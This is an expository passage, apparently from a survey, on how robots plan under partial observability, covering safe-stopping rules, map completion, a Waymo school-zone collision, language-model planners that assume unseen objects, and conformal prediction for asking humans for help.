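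The proof that FASTER is safe works one step at a time. The first path lies in free space and ends with a stop. At each later step, the planner either finds a new path that also meets these conditions or keeps the old one. The proof assumes that the map contains no errors and that nothing in the surroundings moves. The drones got their positions from an external motion-capture system, so these flights did not test what happens when a drone misjudges where it is.

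### Trusting a prediction only in familiar places

A robot could go faster than the stopping rule allows if it could reliably predict what is beyond its view. People do something like this when they walk briskly round a corner in their own house. But a neural network trained in one kind of building may make poor predictions in another, and its output may not show that they are poor.

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, add a check for whether a scene is familiar. One network predicts collisions from camera images. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs images well if they resemble its training images and badly otherwise, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar scene. The robot uses the collision predictor in familiar scenes and switches to a cautious default in unfamiliar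 ones. In familiar types of surroundings, it drove 50% faster than a safe baseline. In new ones, the cautious default let it collect training images safely, so that those surroundings could become familiar too.

The check applies only to the image, and a familiar corridor looks the same whether or not somebody has left a cart round the corner. The method therefore protects a robot from a new type of building better than from an unusual event in a building it knows.

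*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) describes a check for unfamiliar driving scenes that first picks out the parts of the image that most influence the driving network. It detected such scenes better than earlier methods. *CARE* (2025) reports that navigation models using ordinary camera images can do badly around new objects or after a change of camera. It adds a module that bends the planned path away from obstacles. In the best cases, this eliminated collisions on trips to a goal and let a robot explore 10.7 times as far before colliding.

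*Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) also uses learned collision predictors. Several networks estimate the chance of a collision for each of a fixed set of manoeuvres, and the system averages their estimates. If the drone reaches a dead end, it stops and gathers information by turning on the spot until it finds a safe direction.

A more recent test suggests that robots need a separate check of this kind. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested whether the scores navigation models give their possible moves could predict collisions. The accuracy of these predictions ranged from 0.30 to 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Distances measured by a depth sensor reached 0.76 to 0.83 on one of the benchmarks. The robot's recent movements reached 0.86 to 0.98, but mainly because a robot that has just bumped into something often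 bumps into it again. Predicting the first contact required the depth measurements.

### Predicting the map to choose where to look

A prediction can also help a robot decide which frontier to visit. *Enhancing Exploration Efficiency using Uncertainty-Aware Information Prediction* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2024) explains why a map with 0.5 in every unknown cell is a poor guide to what the robot will see from a frontier. The simplest programs let the sensor's simulated beam pass through all unknown cells, so they predict that the robot will see as far as the sensor can reach. Programs that use the probabilities underestimate the view instead. If each unknown cell has a 50% chance of stopping the beam, the beam has only a 3% chance of passing through five of them. These programs therefore predict that the robot will observe about two unknown cells along each beam, even in an empty hall.

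A map completion, which is a prediction of the unobserved part of the map, gives a more realistic estimate. Aladum and Ahmed (2026), in *MAPLE*, generate several completions without training a neural network. Their method builds on the Mondrian process, a random procedure that keeps cutting a rectangle into smaller ones with horizontal and vertical lines. The resulting pattern looks a little like a floor plan. At each planning step, the program does the following:

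1. It measures the walls the robot has seen, the spacing between them and the typical width of the rooms.
2. It extends some of the observed walls and open spaces into the unknown area, by random lengths based on those measurements.
3. It cuts the rest of the unknown area into rooms, favouring cuts that line up with existing walls, until the rooms are about the size of those nearby.
4. It deletes pieces of wall that connect to nothing and opens doorways into areas that would otherwise be sealed off. This gives one completion.
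5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has 16 completions.
6. For each frontier, it simulates the sensor in each completion and counts the unknown cells that the robot would see from there.
7. It averages the 16 counts and divides by the length of the path to the frontier. The robot drives to the frontier with the highest score and updates its map, and the process starts again.

Suppose there are three completions and two frontiers. Frontier A is 4 metres away, and the robot would see 120, 100 or 80 new cells from it. The average is 100, so A scores 25 cells per metre. Frontier B is 10 metres away, and the robot would see 600, 150 or 90 new cells from it. The average is 280, so B scores 28 and the robot goes there. A would have been the better choice in two of the three completions, but the possibility of a large room behind B raises B's average enough to give it the higher score.

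The program simulates the sensor separately in each completion because an average of the completions can be misleading. Suppose each of four completions has a wall across the beam, at a different distance. In the averaged map, each of those four cells has a 25% chance of being wall. A program that treats the cells as independent would calculate a 32% chance that the beam passes all four, although a wall stops it in every completion.

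### What the predictions added

Aladum and Ahmed tested MAPLE in simulation on ten university floor plans and ten maps made by real robots, with sensor ranges of 5, 10 and 20 metres. A robot using MAPLE travelled 4–23% less to see 90% of the area than one that always went to the nearest frontier.

MAPLE did not always beat the nearest-frontier rule. On one map with few right angles, its routes were 8% longer at a range of 5 metres and 5% longer at 10 metres, but 26% shorter at 20 metres. All the tests assumed perfect sensors and exact knowledge of the robot's position.

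On the floor plans, MapEx, an earlier program that completes maps with trained neural networks, predicted individual cells more accurately than MAPLE by most measures, but MAPLE needed 46% less travel at the shortest sensor range. The two needed about the same travel on the floor plans at 20 metres, and MapEx needed slightly less on the robot-made maps at the longer ranges. Most of the difference at short range came from how the programs used their predictions. When Aladum and Ahmed made MapEx simulate the sensor separately in each of its predictions, its travel on the floor plans at 5 metres fell by 48%.

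They also removed the steps that fit MAPLE's completions to the walls the robot had seen. Without these steps, the predictions were no better than chance at telling wall cells from free ones, but the robot did not consistently travel further. At 5 metres on the floor plans, the full version needed 9.5% more travel than the reduced one. This suggests that much of MAPLE's advantage comes from expecting some walls beyond each frontier and from weighing the view against the distance, rather than from knowing where the walls are. The nearest-frontier rule does neither, so comparing MAPLE with it does not isolate the value of accurate prediction.

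Ericson and Jensfelt (2024), in *Beyond the Frontier*, instead trained a network called Floorist to predict missing walls, using about 6.4 million partial maps from 164 university floor plans. The network draws the walls as line segments, choosing one endpoint at a time, much as a language model chooses words. Ericson and Jensfelt then used the predicted walls to estimate how many new cells the robot would see from each frontier.

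Without any prediction, the median error was 1,195 cells, and the estimate was too high 98% of the time. A network that predicted the map as an image reduced the median error to 452 cells, and Floorist reduced it to 236. In a real office, Floorist correctly predicted a corridor with a room next to it, but put the room in the middle of the corridor instead of at the end.

Ericson and Jensfelt tested only these estimates, not complete exploration runs, and their earlier work had found that predictions can make exploration worse. In MAPLE's results, a more accurate map did not reliably lead to a shorter trip, so better estimates alone may not make exploration more efficient. İşleyen and colleagues also point out that a robot that has to complete the map must eventually visit every informative frontier, so a good prediction mostly changes the order of its visits. In their experiments, the travel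 needed to reach a frontier mattered more than the amount of information there.

Their robot also rechecks its destination on the way. If other readings have already revealed what it was going to see, it gives up the trip and picks a new destination. This limits how far it drives on an outdated prediction.

### When a wrong prediction causes a crash

MAPLE uses its completions only to rank frontiers. The path to the chosen frontier runs through space the robot has already observed to be free. If the large room predicted behind B does not exist, the robot has driven 10 metres to see only a small area, and it corrects the map when it arrives.

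The same mistake is much more serious if the robot relies on the prediction to set its speed. The earlier robot has a delay of 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s². Suppose it can see only 5 metres ahead, but predicts that the next 5 metres are also free and drives at 7.2 m/s. If there is an obstacle just beyond its view, the robot travels 3.6 m before the brakes act, has 1.4 m left to slow down, and hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s.

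How often the prediction can acceptably be wrong depends on how serious a mistake would be. In the corridor example, trying the shortcut was worthwhile even if it was blocked up to 40% of the time. Driving 100 metres at 7.2 m/s instead of the safe 4.6 m/s saves less than 8 seconds. If a crash counts as an hour's delay, the higher speed saves time on average only if it causes a crash less than once in about 470 such trips. If a crash could injure somebody, the acceptable rate would be far lower.

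Overall accuracy can hide errors of this kind. The network that Kim and colleagues used to complete maps classified 98% of cells correctly but found only 55% of the occupied ones. Most cells were free, so it could miss many walls and still score well. Its predictions may be good enough for comparing frontiers, but not for deciding where it is safe to drive at speed.

### A child hidden by stopped cars

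The stopping rule depends on free space staying free until the robot gets there. That may not happen beside a row of stopped cars. The lane ahead can be clear for 50 metres, yet a person hidden between two cars 5 metres away could step into it.

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and quickly crossed the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car, which had no passengers, was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone and had left a 15-mph school zone about 40 feet earlier. The girl reported minor injuries.

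Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that one of its cars detected a pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge from behind an SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

That comparison is about how the car reacted once the girl was visible. The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is also investigating how the car behaved before then. In the *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation, NHTSA lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those surroundings.

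A small difference in speed can matter a great deal here. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes slightly more distance than stopping from 15 mph at the same deceleration. A car travelling at 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would therefore have stopped before it reached her. This is a rough calculation from rounded speeds, and it ignores that a slower car would have arrived at a different moment.

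It is impractical for a car to pass every parked vehicle slowly enough to stop if somebody steps out. With the braking and delay used earlier, stopping for a person 5 metres ahead would limit the car to about 10 mph. Its speed therefore has to depend partly on the prior probability that somebody is hidden there, which is much higher outside a school at drop-off time than on an empty street at night. Slowing down also gives the car more time to observe each gap before reaching it. The safety board's preliminary report, released on 3 March 2026, did not determine the probable cause of the collision.

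## A language model that plans around a hidden bowl

On the maps in the last two sections, every cell is unknown until a reading or a prediction changes it. A robot that gets its plans from a language model does not start by marking everything unknown, and its plans may depend on things it has never seen.

*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) gives an example from a simulated home. A robot has to put a bowl in the sink, but the bowl is in a closed cabinet, out of the camera's view. One way to get a plan is to show the camera image to a vision-language model (VLM), which produces text from images and text, and ask it what to do. The VLM's plan is on the left below, and the plan on the right is from RoVLaP, a system that plans from a belief.

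```
VLM as planner              RoVLaP

                            navigate-to(cabinet_1)
                            open-container(cabinet_1)
navigate-to(bowl_1)         navigate-to(bowl_1)
grasp(bowl_1)               grasp(bowl_1)
navigate-to(sink_1)         navigate-to(sink_1)
place-on(bowl_1, sink_1)    place-on(bowl_1, sink_1)
```

The VLM plans as if the bowl were within reach, and its plan fails because the cabinet is closed. The prompt included a warning that some objects might be out of sight and that the robot might need to open a container. RoVLaP's plan works whether the bowl is in the cabinet or out in the open.

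### Planning for more than one possibility

RoVLaP also uses a VLM, but only to answer questions about the image. A conventional planning program writes the plan.

1. For each fact that matters to the task, RoVLaP asks a question such as "Is the cabinet currently open?" The VLM can answer "yes", "no" or "unknown".
2. RoVLaP reads off the probability of each answer. If "unknown" is the most likely, the fact gets a probability of 0.5. Otherwise only "yes" and "no" count, so 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" become 0.75.
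3. It adds the log-odds of this result to those from earlier images, as an occupancy grid does. A result of 0.5 changes nothing.
4. It multiplies the probabilities of the separate facts to get a probability for each complete state of the home, and discards states that contradict themselves.
5. Starting with the most likely state, it collects states until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold.
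6. The planning program looks for one sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every collected state. This is called conformant planning.

Suppose the threshold is 90%. The VLM answers "unknown" when asked whether the bowl is in the cabinet, and there is a 10% chance that the cabinet is open. In the two most likely states, the cabinet is closed and the bowl is either inside or outside it. Each state has a probability of 45%. Together they reach the threshold, so the plan has to work in both, and the robot has to open the cabinet.

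The method would fail if the VLM were confidently wrong. If RoVLaP put the chance that the bowl was in the cabinet at only 0.05, the states with the bowl outside would be enough to reach the threshold. The robot would then go straight for the bowl, as in the VLM's plan.

RoVLaP opens the cabinet so that the remaining steps work whether the bowl is inside or on the counter, not to find out where the bowl is. If the bowl was on the counter, the robot has wasted two actions. A value-of-information rule would weigh that waste against the chance of failure, but RoVLaP does not, and Azran and colleagues leave reasoning about sensing actions to future work. This omission hardly matters with one cabinet, but if there are ten closed cabinets, each equally likely to hold the bowl, a plan that must succeed 90% of the time has to open nine of them.

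Azran and colleagues prove that the true state is among the collected ones if the errors in the belief, summed over all the facts, are less than the threshold. A bowl at 0.5 adds 0.5 to that sum by itself. They also prove that repeated observations of an unchanging scene will eventually bring the total error below the threshold. With 20 facts, each visible in a quarter of the images, and a VLM that always assigns the correct answer a probability of at least 60% when a fact is visible, 31 images are enough for a threshold of 90%. This second result requires every fact to be visible some of the time, so it does not cover the inside of a closed cabinet. It also fails if the VLM keeps making the same mistake, which would mislead RoVLaP as a smooth wall misleads a sonar.

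### Success rates

Azran and colleagues compared three methods on household tasks, where harder tasks needed more actions. All three methods used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. In the first, the VLM did the planning. In the second, the VLM answered questions about the image, as in RoVLaP, but the system chose a single value for each fact and planned from the resulting state. The third was RoVLaP.

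| Tasks | VLM as planner | VLM answers, one state | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Medium | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| Hard | 33.3% | 0.0% | 66.7% |

These results combine several kinds of task, with no separate score for the bowl task. Some of the other tasks involved misread images rather than hidden objects. In one, the robot had to shelve a book, and the VLM mistook an object near the gripper for a book the robot was already holding.

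Planning for several states at once explains only part of the advantage. On simple tasks, RoVLaP's first plan was valid 66.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the method that planned from one state. The two methods produced valid first plans equally often on medium tasks (50.0%) and hard tasks (22.2%). RoVLaP's lead on those tasks must come from later in the task, probably because it combines many images, so one misleading image does not overturn its belief. On medium tasks it called its planner 1.5 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for the one-state method.

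The number of trials seems to have been small, since the percentages could come from as few as 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard trials. Azran and colleagues also left out the kinds of task on which RoVLaP's planning program tended to hang without returning an answer. They excluded these tasks for all three methods, regardless of the results, but in a real kitchen such hangs would count as failures of RoVLaP.

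### Why written plans contain unmarked assumptions

The step `grasp(bowl_1)` makes sense only if there is a bowl and the robot can reach it. The plan does not show whether the VLM saw the bowl or only assumed it was there. The second case is an unmarked assumption, which means the model treats something unseen as observed without recording that it is a guess.

This probably happens because of how language models produce text. A plan has to name objects, and each action assumes something about their state. The model fills in these details by predicting what text is likely to come next, and in ordinary writing about clearing up a kitchen, the usual step after mentioning a bowl is to pick it up. The plan's format does not prevent this, because a plan does not have to record whether the robot has seen the bowl.

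*PhantomFill* (2026) tests the format part of this explanation, using text tasks rather than robot plans. It gives models questions that the evidence cannot answer and varies only how they must reply: in free prose, in a form with an option for "insufficient evidence", or in a form with required fields and without that option. When GPT-5.5 had to choose a sentiment rating from a fixed list, it made one up in 20 out of 20 trials. When the form offered the option, it chose "insufficient evidence" every time. It never invented a customer quote, because the quote field accepted any text and the model wrote a disclaimer there. An action such as `grasp` is more like the rating, since it takes the name of an object and has no room for a disclaimer.

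Adding an "unknown" option did not help every model. With this option, Claude Sonnet still made up answers 90% of the time, and nine models with downloadable weights did so 60–100% of the time. The format therefore explains some models' behaviour much better than others'. RoVLaP's results cannot show how much the format matters for robots, because RoVLaP changes the format, the planner and the treatment of uncertainty at once.

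### Instructions that mention absent objects

The role of likely continuations has less direct support, mostly from a study of instructions that do not match the scene. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models with prompts from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each prompt contained a task and a list of the objects in the scene, and the model had to turn the task into a set of goals, such as "soap inside washing machine". Any object missing from the list was absent from the scene, so the models did not have to guess what was in closed cupboards.

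Chakraborty and colleagues altered the prompts in four ways, which gave them 2,574 mismatched prompts:

- **Extra object:** the task mentions something that is not in the scene and that the robot does not need.
- **Missing object:** the scene lacks something that the robot needs.
- **Renamed objects:** the scene lists a "pail" where the task mentions a "bucket".
- **Wrong scene:** the scene contains none of the objects that the robot needs.

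The table gives the results of five models in VirtualHome. Each figure is the percentage of objects in the model's output that were not on the list.

| Model | Original prompt | Extra object | Missing object | Renamed objects | Wrong scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
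| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Chakraborty and colleagues report hallucination rates up to 40 times those of the original prompts. The multiple depends heavily on the original rate. GPT-4o's rate in the wrong scene was about 37 times its original rate. The rate for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 only tripled, from 19.7% to 57.1%, but ended up higher than GPT-4o's.

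The four kinds of error also differ in how much harm they would do. A model that writes "bucket" for "pail" has probably recognised the object but used the wrong label, which a program could correct. This was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common error. In one of the extra-object prompts, the task warned the robot not to bump into a printer that was not there. The model added the goal of not touching the printer, and the robot would almost certainly meet that goal. An invented washing machine is more serious, because the robot may search for it or try to press buttons that do not exist.

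Models tended to invent objects that were central to the task. When both the soap and the washing machine were missing, they typically invented the washing machine but not the soap. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to words that often occur together. Their explanation fits the idea that language models produce likely continuations, but they did not test this directly because they did not vary how often the words appeared together in training text.

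Models could have avoided these errors by returning an empty set of goals, but few did. Among the outputs that contained no invented objects, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused or returned nothing in 74% of wrong-scene cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66% and Llama-3.3-70B in 19%. When only one object was missing, the highest rate among the five models compared was 20%. The remaining outputs used objects that were present for some other purpose. For example, when asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one, a model turned on the shower.

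Correcting the models helped in some cases. Llama-3-8B mentioned the extra objects in 61% of cases before Chakraborty and colleagues told it which of its objects did not exist, and in none afterward. In the wrong scene, it still mentioned 25% of the missing objects, down from 66%.

More reasoning did not reliably help. In VirtualHome's wrong scenes, 36.0% of the objects that Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned were invented when it reasoned before answering, compared with 18.4% when it did not. The reasoning from two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 included both the washing machine's absence from the list and the inference that the task implied one. The models then included the washing machine in their final goals without marking it as a guess.

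### Turning assumptions into a decision tree

Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, use such remarks to choose the robot's next action. They noticed that when a language model explains its choices, it usually ties each action to a single assumption, such as that a cabinet might contain something useful. It rarely compares the assumptions with one another. Their system, PCE, adds that comparison in three stages:

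1. A planner proposes an action and explains its reasoning.
2. A composer picks out the assumptions and arranges them in a decision tree, adding new ones where necessary. Each branching point is an assumption that may be true or false, and each path, at most three assumptions long, ends in an action.
3. An evaluator scores every path, and the robot takes the action with the highest score.

The same language model does all three jobs. The score of a path is

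U = L · G − λC

where L is the estimated probability that the assumptions on the path are right, G is how far the action would then advance the goal, and C is the distance the robot has to travel or the length of the message it has to send. The weight λ sets how much the cost counts.

Suppose a robot is looking for a cupcake and estimates a 0.6 probability that the cupcake is in the living room. Going there has a gain of 0.8 and a cost of 0.3, which gives a score of 0.18 with λ = 1. In the other path, the cupcake is somewhere else and the robot's partner, Bob, knows where. This path has a probability of 0.28, a gain of 0.7 and a cost of 0.05 for the message, which gives a score of 0.146, so the robot goes to the living room. If the living room were further away and the cost of going there rose to 0.4, the score would fall to 0.08 and the robot would ask Bob first.

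This resembles an expected utility calculation, except that it doesn't add up an action's value across all the scenarios where it would help. Suppose going to the kitchen would help in two scenarios, each with a probability of 0.3, and going to the bedroom would help in one with a probability of 0.4. If the gains and costs are equal, PCE picks the bedroom, although the kitchen has a 0.6 chance of being useful.

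In one test, a robot was looking for a loaf of bread. It had already searched the bedroom, but the planner proposed going back. The composer listed two assumptions, that the bread was in the bedroom and that it was in the kitchen. The evaluator gave the first a very low probability because the robot's log included the earlier search, and the robot went to the kitchen.

Seo and colleagues tested PCE on pairs of simulated robots that shared household tasks. With GPT-4o mini, PCE averaged 42.8 steps per task, compared with 46.8 to 64.0 for four earlier systems. It sent 1.7 messages per task, while the others sent 6 to 10. Much of this advantage came from the first stage, the planner, which took 46.7 steps on its own. Adding the tree and the scores reduced the steps by about 8% but used 66% more text. These averages come from only ten tasks.

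The scores rest on rough estimates. Experts judged 80.6% of the composer's assumptions valid. The evaluator's probability estimates differed from the experts' by an average of 0.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the experts had used all five ratings equally often, always answering 3 would have given an average error of 1.2. The evaluator did give lower scores to scenarios with an invalid assumption, 2.51 on average compared with 3.63 for the rest.

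Twelve people also worked with the system. They needed 72 steps with PCE, 76 with a version that could not send messages, and 114 with a version that had to send one before every physical action. Participants complained that the constant messages from this last version interrupted their work.

### Common sense as a prior

A language model's guesses about a home are often good. Bowls are usually in kitchens, and a robot that ignores this will waste time searching the bathroom. The hidden-bowl plan went wrong because it treated the guess as a fact.

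Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*, use the same kind of guess as a prior. Their system, CoCo-TAMP, already has information about the rooms and surfaces in a home but not where the objects are. It prompts GPT-4o with a multiple-choice question, such as whether a toaster is in (A) the kitchen, (B) the bathroom, (C) the living room or (D) the garage. It then uses the probabilities of all the letters as the prior, rather than just the chosen letter. It gets a prior for the surfaces in the same way, with a second question.

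From then on, the system updates the belief with Bayes' rule, taking into account how much of a place the robot has seen. Suppose the robot is looking for an apple and its prior is 0.7 for the kitchen, 0.2 for the living room and 0.1 for the bedroom. It looks at half of the kitchen surfaces and finds no apple. With the 1% error rates that the system assumes, the probability of the kitchen falls to 0.54, and the kitchen is still the best place to look. If the robot has instead seen 80% of the surfaces, the probability falls to 0.33, and the living room becomes more likely at 0.45.

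The planner treats looking as an action whose cost is 1 divided by the robot's estimated probability that the object is there. The cost is 2 where the probability is 0.5 and 10 where it is 0.1. This steers the robot towards likely places without ruling out the others.

CoCo-TAMP also learns from objects it was not looking for. People tend to keep similar things together, so a banana on a table makes it more likely that the apple is nearby. The system asks the language model to describe what each object is used for and measures how similar the descriptions are. With four rooms and a similarity of 0.6, it assigns a probability of 0.7 to two objects being in the same room and 0.1 to each of the other rooms. Before applying this rule, it asks the model whether the object is usually found all over the house, as light switches are, because seeing one in the bedroom doesn't help locate the others.

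In simulation, CoCo-TAMP cut planning and execution time by an average of 62.7%, compared with a version that started with equal probabilities and ignored similarities between objects. The simulations covered six layouts, with 50 homes for each. The 72.6% cut on a real robot comes from a single task, moving an apple from the kitchen table to the coffee table in a mock apartment with two rooms and three surfaces. The basic version took 365 seconds and the full version took 100. A version that used only the similarity of objects took 112 seconds, so the language model's prior saved just 12 seconds, because with so few surfaces it had little to narrow down.

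The simulated homes came from a dataset in which people had chosen sensible places for the objects, which favours a common-sense prior. Kim and colleagues therefore tried five more homes with the objects in random places. The versions that used Bayes' rule always finished the task. The versions in which the language model itself revised the belief after each look exceeded the limit of 100 new plans in three of the five homes. The misleading prior slowed the search, but the robot recovered as long as Bayes' rule determined how much each failed look lowered the probability that the object was there.

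### Imagining a second view

A robot's guess about what it can't see can also take the form of a picture. In *LIBERO-Occ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot arm movements. Tests of these models usually keep every important object in plain view. Li and colleagues put obstacles between the camera and the objects in 2,000 simulated tabletop tasks. They kept only tasks that the original movements could still complete, and left out those in which the target was almost invisible.

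The paper's own model, VIM, first generates an image of what a camera on the robot's wrist would see. It then chooses its movements using both this image and the real one from the main camera. During training it had real images from both cameras, so it could learn how the two views relate. In the tests it had only the main camera.

| Model | Original tasks | Tasks with obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.75% | 47.95% |
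| UniVLA | 88.25% | 57.10% |
| VIM, imagined second view | 90.75% | 65.05% |
| VIM, real second view | 93.00% | 74.00% |

UniVLA is the closest comparison, because Li and colleagues built VIM on the same underlying model. UniVLA was also the best of the five existing models on the tasks with obstacles. OpenVLA-OFT was the best on the original tasks, but its success rate fell by half when obstacles blocked the view.

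VIM computes the imagined view from the main image and the instruction, so the view contains no new information about this particular scene. Its value of information, as defined in the first section, is zero, and an agent that made perfect use of the main image would gain nothing from it.

Real models do not make perfect use of their images. If the rim of a bowl sticks out from behind a box, the main image already contains considerable evidence about where the rest of the bowl is. To work out its position, VIM needs to know how bowls look from different angles, which it learned from the paired pictures in training. Drawing the second view puts the result in a form that the model can use to choose a movement, much as writing down an intermediate step can help a person solve a sum. Map completion does something similar when it extends the visible part of a wall.

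Another test supports this account. When Li and colleagues gave VIM's imagined pictures to UniVLA, its success rate on a smaller set of trials rose from 55.25% to 62.00%, so the pictures helped even a model that had not produced them. VIM itself succeeded in 65.00% of these trials. Without the training stage devoted to imagining views, its success rate dropped to 36.25%, well below UniVLA's rate without the pictures.

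VIM is less reliable when the main image contains little evidence. It succeeded in 91% of the tasks in which an obstacle hid only the place where an object had to go, but in 35% of those in which it also hid the object. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the imagined view may be wrong in such cases, and suggest that future versions should represent its uncertainty. VIM passes on a single picture without indicating which parts are guesses. If a bowl were behind a closed cabinet door, the main image would not show its rim, and the picture would contain whatever the training examples made most likely.

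## A robot arm that can grasp, look again, lift a cover or leave the object

An imagined picture such as VIM's cannot show that an object may be somewhere else or missing. *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (Koh, Dinesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that allows for both possibilities while it searches. Given an instruction such as "fetch the red can from inside the box", the arm can grasp an object, move its camera to either of two other viewpoints, lift a cover off the container, or leave everything where it is.

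The robot divides its belief among these hypotheses:

- a particular object that it has detected is the target, and is inside the container (one hypothesis for each object)
- a particular object that it has detected is the target, and is outside the container (again one for each object)
- the target is present, but the robot has not detected it yet
- the target is absent.

With two detected objects, there are six hypotheses. The system matches detections from different views by position and colour, so an object stays in the belief while it is out of the camera's view.

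The starting probabilities come from development runs. If the first view contains at least one object, the robot begins with a probability of 0.48 that one of the detected objects is the target, 0.33 that the target is present but unobserved, and 0.19 that it is absent.

### From a VLM's answers to a belief

The robot's observations come from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small VLM from 2025, which answers four multiple-choice questions about each object. Three are about whether the object's colour, shape and markings fit the instruction, and the possible answers are "supported", "contradicted" and "unobservable". The fourth is about whether the object is inside the container. VLMs can favour certain answer letters, so the system asks each question three times with the answers in different positions and averages the scores.

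A program then combines the four answers into one of seven results. If any answer is "contradicted", the object is a mismatch. If all three features are supported, the object is a match, and its position is inside, outside or unknown. In all other cases the object's identity is unknown, with the same three options for its position.

The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It uses counts from the development runs of how often each result occurred when the object was the target inside the container, the target outside it, or something else. Suppose the robot has detected one can, and the result "match, inside" has a probability of 60% if the can is the target and inside the box, 10% if it is the target but outside, and 5% if it is not the target. These percentages are invented, but the starting values are the real ones.

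| Hypothesis | Start | After one "match, inside" | After a second, from another viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| This can, inside | 0.197 | 0.685 | 0.904 |
| This can, outside | 0.285 | 0.165 | 0.061 |
| Target present but unobserved | 0.333 | 0.097 | 0.022 |
| Target absent | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.012 |

The second result counts for less than the first, because the VLM may make the same mistake from both viewpoints. The system raises the probabilities for the nth view of an object to the power 1/√n. Without this correction, the belief after two views would be 0.945 instead of 0.904. An ordinary occupancy grid makes no such correction.

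### KnowNo and conformal prediction

Grasping once the robot's belief passes a fixed level, such as 90%, is unreliable if that belief is badly calibrated. Conformal prediction uses past errors to build a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced the method to robots that plan with language models. An earlier planner, SayCan, preferred skills that were both relevant to the instruction and likely to work in the current state, as the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Ren and colleagues' system, KnowNo, added a rule for when to ask a person. Suppose somebody tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo does the following:

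1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the system records the probability of each letter.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

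The threshold comes from calibration examples with known answers. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. With N examples and an acceptable failure rate ε, the system finds the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉th smallest score, q, and sets the threshold to 1 − q.

For example, with nine examples and an acceptable failure rate of 20%, the system takes the eighth smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, the system keeps both, so the robot asks.

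This works because a new case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the nine examples. Eight times in ten, its score is no higher than the eighth smallest of the nine, and the right option stays in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model gets higher scores on the examples, which lowers the threshold for keeping an option, so the robot asks more often.

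Ren and colleagues prove that KnowNo completes at least the chosen share of tasks. They use 400 calibration examples and a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by its worst step, because the steps are not independent.

The proof makes four assumptions:

- New tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration examples.
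- The text that the language model receives covers the relevant objects.
- The robot can carry out the plan.
- The person always helps correctly.

When part of a room is out of sight, the assumption about the text is the hardest to meet. If the plastic bowl were in a closed cupboard, the text would not mention it. KnowNo might then ask the person for help through option E, but it has no procedure for opening the cupboard to check.

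The table shows two tests on real robots with PaLM-2L, a Google model from 2023. The "simple rule" takes options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a threshold. Ren and colleagues tuned this threshold to give the same planning success as KnowNo.

| Test | Method | Plan correct | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
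| | Simple rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

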